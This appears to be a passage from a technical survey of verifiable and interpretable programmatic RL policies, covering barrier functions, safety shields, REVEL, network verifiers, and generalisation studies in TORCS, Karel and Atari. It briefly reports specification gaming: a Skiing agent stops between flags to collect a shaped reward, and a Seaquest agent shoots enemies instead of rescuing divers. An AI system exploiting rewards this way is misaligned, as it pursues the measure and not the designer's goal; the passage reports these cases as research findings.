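A racing program could satisfy both TORCS properties and still drive into a wall, because the proofs cover how the program responds to its inputs but not how its actions affect the car. Verifying a policy by itself is called open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification also includes the dynamics, the equations that determine the next state from the current state and the action.

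Closed-loop proofs often rely on an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every permitted start, contains no unsafe state, and that the policy never leaves. One way to find such a set is to look for a barrier function E with three properties:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E never increases from one step to the next.

For example, suppose a policy halves a cart's distance x from the centre at every step. The cart starts within 1 unit of the centre and must never be more than 2 units away. The function E(x) = x² − 1 is at most zero at every start and above 3 at every unsafe position. E never increases from one step to the next, since x²/4 − 1 ≤ x² − 1. It therefore stays at or below zero, which proves that the cart is always safe without simulating any runs.

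In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019), the same kind of argument applies to an inverted pendulum. The program extracted from a neural policy is

```
torque = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity
```

If the pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright, turning at no more than 20 degrees per second, it always stays within 90 degrees of upright and turns at less than 90 degrees per second. The proof depends on the pendulum's mass and length, so a heavier pendulum needs a new proof.

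The safety proof also applies only if the program controls the pendulum. Zhu and colleagues warn that a proof for the program "does not automatically lift" to the network it came from, because the network may behave in ways that the program doesn't capture, even if the program imitates it very closely. To use the proof, one can either run the program instead of the network or use the program to guard the network.

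### A program that guards a network

The second option is called a shield. The network normally chooses the action, and the verified program takes over when that action could lead out of the proven region. Zhu and colleagues build and use their shields as follows:

1. **Imitate.** A random search adjusts the constants of a linear program so that its actions come close to the network's on the states the program visits. Unsafe states carry a large penalty.
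2. **Prove.** A solver looks for a barrier function, usually a polynomial of degree four.
3. **Divide.** If the solver finds none, the method shrinks the set of starting states and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, the method picks a start that the proof doesn't cover and builds another program for it. The result is a program with several branches.
4. **Guard.** At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would produce. If that state is in the proven region, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program chooses the action.

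The system then stays safe indefinitely, whatever the network does. This guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are known and disturbances stay within stated bounds. The method also treats time as a series of short steps, 0.01 seconds each in the experiments. Step 3 may never finish, although it did on all 15 test tasks.

Each task had 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. On seven tasks the network never failed and the shield never intervened. On the other eight, the network failed without the shield, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows four of these eight tasks. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles, so lower is better.

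| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shielded network settled faster than the program alone on all 15 tasks, which is a good reason to keep the network. But the paper doesn't report how fast the network settles without a shield, so its claim that shielding retains performance is only partly tested. The shield never intervened on seven of the tasks, so it can't have changed the outcome there. On the oscillator it overrode nearly 2 per cent of the network's decisions, and about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

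A more flexible barrier allows the network more freedom but takes longer to evaluate. On a self-driving task, raising the degree of the barrier polynomial from four to eight reduced interventions by only 4 per cent, while the extra running time rose from 7 to 27 per cent. At degree two, the solver found no proof within two hours.

Shields are also quick to replace. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in the cart-pole task by 15 centimetres, a network trained on the old pole failed three times in 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in 239 seconds, and it prevented all three failures. Networks of that size took at least 1,500 seconds to train.

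The network also helped build the shield. Zhu and colleagues first tried to train a linear pendulum controller directly, with its output limited to between −1 and 1, but many attempts failed. When they used the network as an oracle, they quickly found a controller that met the limit.

### REVEL: safety during training

A shield built after training can't prevent accidents during training, when the agent tries actions it knows little about. A shield built beforehand and never changed may, if it is cautious, keep the agent from discovering better behaviour. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method that improves the shield as training proceeds.

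At any time, the policy consists of a network f, a shield g and a proven region φ:

```
if every state that f's action could lead to lies in φ
then take f's action
else take g's action
```

"Could lead to" refers to a worst-case model, which gives a range of possible next states for each state and action. Training starts from a hand-written safe shield and repeats PROPEL's three steps with two changes. The lift step trains a network to imitate the current shield instead of adding a correction to it, and the projection step allows only shields that the verifier can prove safe. The update step does not change the shield or the region, so the combined policy remains safe however the network changes.

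The shields are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and use one linear formula in each. To improve a shield, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a formula to each half. Before each adjustment, the verifier finds a range of constants for which every formula is safe, and REVEL keeps the new constants within that range. REVEL never has to verify a network, which matters because the best network verifiers in 2020 could not verify any of the networks from these experiments within half an hour.

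The guarantee is that every policy used during training is safe, even in the worst case that the model allows. There is also a theorem about performance. With the notation used for PROPEL, the average cost of the shields exceeds that of the best permitted program by

O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

The new term contains ζ, an upper limit on the probability that the shield intervenes. When the shield acts, the network learns nothing useful from that step, so frequent interventions weaken the bound. Like PROPEL's theorem, this one assumes a convex cost.

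Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, which was penalized for safety violations, and with CPO, which is designed to keep violations below a limit. DDPG and CPO both violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten tasks. The table shows the average number of violations per run for five tasks, and the time REVEL spent on its network and its shield.

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL, network | REVEL, shield |
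|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

REVEL lost little return by staying safe. It matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks and was only slightly worse on two others. It did better than a fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on noisy road and mountain car. In cruise control, where the agent must follow another car closely, DDPG and CPO crashed in the sample runs. The fixed shield braked early, while REVEL closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a collision.

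The main drawback was computation time. On eight of the tasks, the shield took 87 per cent of the training time on average, and in the slowest case it took nearly eight hours. Anderson and colleagues also had to write by hand a worst-case model for each task. REVEL can't correct this model during training, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real system behaves worse than the model allows.

### Verifying the network directly

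If a solver could verify the network itself, there would be less need for a program. Kohler and colleagues measured how much harder verification gets as networks grow, using small networks from 2×2 to 16×16. They generated 500 random queries for each task and timed those with the answer UNSAT, which a proof of safety requires. Verification time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to run. The experiment doesn't show how much easier trees would be to verify, because they need different software and their times would not have been comparable, so Kohler and colleagues left them out.

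Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a leading tool, α,β-CROWN, and reports that it scales much better than methods that pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. α,β-CROWN encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's total input x lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. The tool combines these bounds layer by layer into a guaranteed range for the network's output. If that range is too wide to rule out the forbidden action, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one.

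An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest again focused on scale and speed. The tools have also reached commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows MATLAB users how to verify networks that give aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions. Reluplex's early results were also on networks for this purpose.

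The 2018 comparison between three seconds for a tree and up to an hour for a network is therefore out of date. Repeating it with a current verifier would show how much of the gap remains. I expect the gap to be much smaller for open-loop queries about small control networks.

Closed-loop verification is still harder. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), some tools handle the network and the dynamics together but have limited means of analysing the network. Others analyse them separately, which copes better with large networks but makes the two results harder to combine. *Vancomycert* (2026) reports that tools that calculate all reachable states step by step accumulate approximation errors, so they can't give guarantees for unlimited time. Exact methods can also be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deep networks, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using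 Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026). In that paper, Harapanahalli and Coogan train the network together with a certificate of its behaviour, so that the finished controller comes with a proof.

*Vancomycert* also describes a method called VerSAILLE that avoids the time limit. It starts from a rule for which actions are allowed in each state, already proven safe for unlimited time. An open-loop verifier then checks that the network always follows the rule. If it does, the guarantee applies to the network too, and no shield is needed at run time. The method has been demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance. It still needs a simple, provable description of safe behaviour, but not a program that imitates the network.

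Programs still have a clear advantage when verification must run repeatedly during training, as in REVEL, or when a network fails verification and needs a guard. But even faster verifiers need a correct model of the environment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the learning environment among the open problems for shields. Anderson and colleagues warn that a user who describes the environment or the safety requirement badly may trust a guarantee that doesn't apply.

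## How well does a program carry prior knowledge?

REVEL's worst-case models contain knowledge that people write down before training. People can also add knowledge through the program itself. A designer chooses the language and the sketch before the search, and anyone who understands the finished program can edit it. If a language model writes the program, it also adds knowledge from its training text, whether or not anyone requested it.

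Bhupatiraju and colleagues listed alignment with priors among the aims of policy improvement. Because those priors can be wrong, testing a policy in situations its training didn't cover is more informative than checking whether it agrees with them.

### What the racing sketch decides in advance

In plain words, the sketch that Verma and colleagues wrote for the TORCS racing car is:

```
program    = a controller
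             or: if condition then program else program
controller = c1 × (target − latest reading)
           + c2 × (sum of target − reading over the last five readings)
           + c3 × (previous reading − latest reading)
condition  = c0 + weighted sum of the latest readings > 0
             or: two conditions joined by "and" or "or"
```

The designers also simplified the task by using only 29 sensors and two controls, the steering and the accelerator, although TORCS provides up to 89 sensors and five controls. The search determines which sensors to read, how many branches to use (up to five nested if-statements), when to switch between controllers, and the values of the constants c. It's less clear whether the designers or the search set the target. It is a known constant in the sketch, but the accelerator program discussed earlier has a target of 0.44 in one branch and 0.40 in the other.

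No program in this sketch can multiply two readings or remember a bend from the previous lap. A racing driver swings from the outside of a bend to the inside and out again. Because each controller aims for a fixed target, a program could imitate this only crudely, by switching between targets.

Let π* be the best policy of any kind, e* the best program that the sketch permits, and e the program that the search finds. The return lost by using e is then

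R(π*) − R(e) = [R(π*) − R(e*)] + [R(e*) − R(e)].

The first bracket is the representation gap, which the designer sets by choosing the sketch and which searching cannot reduce. A richer language may shrink this gap but makes e* harder to find, and without any sketch the racing search found nothing usable in twelve hours.

### Does the sketch work as a regulariser?

Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch can act as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. Their network has enough weights to adapt to every bend of a particular track, while the accelerator program reads two sensors and has a handful of constants.

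They tested this by moving both policies, without further training, to four tracks of comparable difficulty. The program completed all four, while the network crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The program trained on Aalborg drove two of these tracks, and its average reward per step was higher on both (67.5 and 57.7) than on Aalborg (54.9).

The blocked-sensor test described earlier supports the same conclusion. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors failed 90 per cent of the time, the program drove 200 metres on one track and 287 on the other, compared with 17 and 20 for the network. The programs depend on these two sensors, so the test was not biased in their favour.

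However, the two cars differed in more than the form of their policies. The program drove more slowly on its training tracks and read fewer sensors, and either difference could affect how well a car drives on an unfamiliar track.

### A more cautious network

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers that had reported better generalisation for programs, including both TORCS papers. They suspected that the racing programs did well on new tracks because they drove slowly, and they tested this by changing the network's reward. At each step the reward is

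β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues tried β = 0.5.

For a car that points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V(β − |d|). When d is 0.6, the original reward (β = 1) is 0.4V, so the car gains by going faster, but the cautious reward (β = 0.5) is −0.1V, so the car gains by slowing down. Halving β makes speed worthwhile only when the car is fairly close to the centre and well aligned with the track.

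The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column gives the number of cautious networks that could finish each track. Only networks that had learned to finish their training track were tested on the unfamiliar ones.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
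| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the program on all three tracks, and none crashed on the new tracks. Changing the reward was enough to get this benefit without a program.

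The results for CG-Speedway-1 are less clear. The cautious networks there were slower than the program on every track, yet three of the 13 crashed on one new track and four on the other. If slow driving alone explained the program's safety, these networks should have been at least as safe. But the program's results come from only three runs, so this is weak evidence for an advantage of the program form.

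Training cautious networks was also unreliable. Most runs never completed a lap of their own track, and only a third of the 30 networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 could finish CG Track 2. Extraction doesn't avoid this problem, because the search needs a working network as its oracle.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs too would stop generalising if a search could optimise them better for their training tracks. PROPEL's programs are faster than those of NDPS but completed only half of their transfers to unfamiliar tracks. This fits the conjecture, but it isn't a direct test because the two studies used different combinations of tracks. Even if the conjecture is right, the sketch still works as a regulariser, because it limits how closely a policy can fit its training track. The cautious reward limits a network in another way.

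They didn't repeat the blocked-sensor test. Slow driving is a less likely explanation for that result, because the network crashed after about 20 metres, and a car starting from rest hasn't built up much speed by then. The network was presumably never trained with missing readings. A fair comparison would require training a network with sensors that fail at random and then repeating the test.

### Which part was due to the program?

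In Karel, a grid world with a robot, Trivedi and colleagues trained programs and networks on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 squares. The networks almost always failed on the larger grids. One network took the whole grid as input, so its input changed completely when the grid grew. Another received only the few readings that Karel programs use and included an LSTM, a type of network with a learned memory.

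Rajabpour and colleagues kept those few readings but replaced the LSTM with a plain network that also receives its own last action. The last action matters because a robot's surroundings can be the same going up a staircase as going down. The table gives average returns on the large grids, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, LSTM | Network, last action |
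|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The plain network matched or beat the programs on all five tasks. In the maze, an agent that senses only its neighbouring squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The useful prior knowledge was therefore in the choice of what the agent senses. The designers of Karel's language made that choice, and a network can benefit from it as much as a program can. The LSTM received the same inputs and still failed, so the type of network matters too. Some of the improvement may also come from tuning, since Rajabpour and colleagues searched a range of 216 combinations of settings.

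The other test was a parking task in which a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The programs, which follow a method from 2020, are state machines. They stay in one mode, such as "forward and left", until a condition like "too close to the car in front" switches them to another. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units, and testing used gaps of 11 to 12.

Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Averaged over all runs, however, the networks solved 18 per cent of the test cases and the programs 16 per cent. The programs' success rate fell less between training and test, but it was only 26 per cent in training, compared with 86 per cent for the networks.

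Based on these experiments, only a small part of the benefit might be due to the program form itself. That part includes the program's combination of speed and safety after training on CG-Speedway-1, the two reliable parking programs, and possibly the resistance to blocked sensors. The large gaps in the original papers came mostly from rewards and inputs, which a designer can change without writing a program.

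### A wrong cue in Pong

Sparse inputs help a policy generalise partly because they remove misleading cues. When nobody knows in advance which cues are misleading, a readable policy can help people find them.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build Atari agents that base their decisions on named quantities. One component lists the objects on the screen with their positions. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions based on these quantities, and VIPER turns the network into a decision tree.

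Tracing the decisions of a Pong tree showed that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It did this because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, which gives the heights of that paddle and the ball a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more dependable cue.

To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. An ordinary image-based network failed in the same way. It had seemed to be playing sensibly because its importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's decision, marked the ball and both paddles.

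A missing object is an unfamiliar input, so a drop in score doesn't by itself prove that the policy relied on that object. Another variant of the game avoids this objection by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it once it has returned the ball. Many policies fail there too.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. It then scored 17.5 in the normal game, up from 17.2, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

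*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes a quicker repair. One of the six conditions in its Pong program read the opponent's height:

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT"
    else:               return "RIGHT"
```

In Atari Pong, "LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. Without retraining, the edited program scored about the same as before in the normal game, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stopped moving. The edit was unusually easy because the opponent's paddle and the ball are at almost the same height in normal play, so the threshold of 0.25 still worked.

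### An edit that changes the goal

The Pong policy pursued the right goal using the wrong cue, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, the problem was the reward. According to the manual, players should rescue as many divers as they can, but the game rewards the agent for shooting enemies and not for each diver it saves. The trained network and the program extracted from it therefore shot sharks and didn't bring the divers they had collected to the surface.

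The researchers added one rule at the top of the 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

Before the edit, the program saved at least one diver in 18.6 per cent of cases. Afterwards it did so in 98.5 per cent.

That measure is close to what the rule controls, so the improvement isn't surprising. The measure doesn't show how many divers the submarine saves in a game, which is the goal in the manual. The new rule also takes priority over all the others, so while it applies, the submarine goes straight up without shooting. A person who adds such a rule should check how it affects the other things the policy did well.

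A person can also suggest how to divide a task. In Tennis, no tree program of up to 64 nodes could match the network. The same researchers extracted one 32-node program for play above the net and another for play below it, then joined them with a check of which side the player is on. The combined program did better than a single 64-node program.

### When the designer is wrong

Delfosse and colleagues guided their agents in nine games by removing inputs and actions that they considered unimportant, and in some games by adding rewards. The table shows average scores over three training runs for five of the games.

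| Game | Without guidance | With guidance | Image-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |

Guidance helped a lot in three games but lowered the score in Boxing. This may be because the designers had removed the objects' previous positions, speeds and velocities, which left the agent with no direct measure of how its opponent was moving. Someone who reads the finished tree won't notice the omission, because the missing inputs don't appear in it.

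A reasonable belief can backfire, as it did in Skiing. The skier has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end of the run, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward at every step based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and collect the reward there. After they added a reward for speed, the guided agent reached the score in the table. They could correct the mistake because it was easy to see that the agent had stopped. A mistaken belief that makes a policy only slightly worse would be much harder to notice.

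The language can also lack something the policy needs. Delfosse and colleagues tested this by removing relations such as distance and speed from the inputs. The trees got worse in six of the nine games, but networks got noticeably worse in only one. A tree that tests one number at a time can't work out a distance from two positions, as a network can. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* reports a similar result. Its trees can test the difference between two readings. Without this ability, no tree, however many nodes it had, came close to its network on the Atari games.

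A policy also can't respond to anything its input doesn't name. In Seaquest, a program can't learn to come up for air if the list of objects leaves out the oxygen gauge. In Ms Pac-Man, some object detectors treat the maze walls as background, so a program that relies on those detectors can't find its route.

### Instructions from people who don't program

Delfosse and colleagues are experts who knew their own system, but 29 of the 34 people who taught the simulated car in the *InterPReT* study had little or no experience developing AI. Half only demonstrated how to drive, and an ordinary network learned from their recordings. The other half could also give instructions, which a language model turned into the structure of a program.

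On the track used for teaching, both groups' cars were about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 for the instructed programs and 49.6 for the networks. But the people who gave instructions needed much less recorded driving, about 5,500 demonstrations (presumably single time steps) compared with 9,700. Their programs were also faster than the networks in new conditions, by 8.1 points on ten unfamiliar tracks, 8.5 points from awkward starting positions, and 11.0 points when random errors disturbed the controls. These estimates are uncertain because each group had only 17 people. On the unfamiliar tracks, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 14.4 points.

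The people who gave instructions found the system no harder to use. They recognised that their car drove well on the track where they had taught it, but their expectations for unfamiliar tracks were not significantly higher than the other group's.

The Karel results leave open whether an ordinary network could have done as well with better inputs. The researchers tested this by having the language model compute useful quantities from the same instructions and feed them into a network. The structured programs still drove faster in every condition, which is better evidence for the program form than the racing and Karel comparisons. However, the comparison somewhat favours the structured programs, because all the recordings came from people who were teaching one and stopped when it drove well.

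The program's constants come only from the demonstrations. If a demonstrator says "go fast" but drives slowly, the program will use that slow speed for "fast". It also can't follow an instruction to drive faster than the demonstrator did.

### What a language model brings in

The instructions people wrote in this study were short, averaging 55 tokens, and the language model filled in the rest. If someone asked only that the car stay in the middle of the road, the model had to specify how the car's position and heading should affect the steering. It also proposed starting values for the constants, such as 0.30 for the sideways offset of the road ahead and −0.40 for its direction, and training then adjusted them.

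These decisions are prior knowledge too, although nobody in the study had expressed them. But they weren't enough by themselves. When the language model designed the program without human instructions, the cars were slower in every condition. The researchers suggest that the model's assumptions may have conflicted with the way people drove.

A language model can also supply a complete algorithm. Rajabpour and colleagues designed a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works well and the agent has to remember where it has been. They used FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that uses a queue to explore squares in order of their distance from the start. The program reached the maximum return of 1 on 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 grids,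 while a network with a learned memory averaged about 0.1 on both.

The result is plausible, because a queue takes one line of Python and is hard for a network to learn. But the program could read the positions of all the walls and the goal, while the network apparently received information only about the squares around the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues had criticised this kind of unequal comparison in earlier work, and here it favours the program. Finding out how much the queue contributes would require giving the network the same map.
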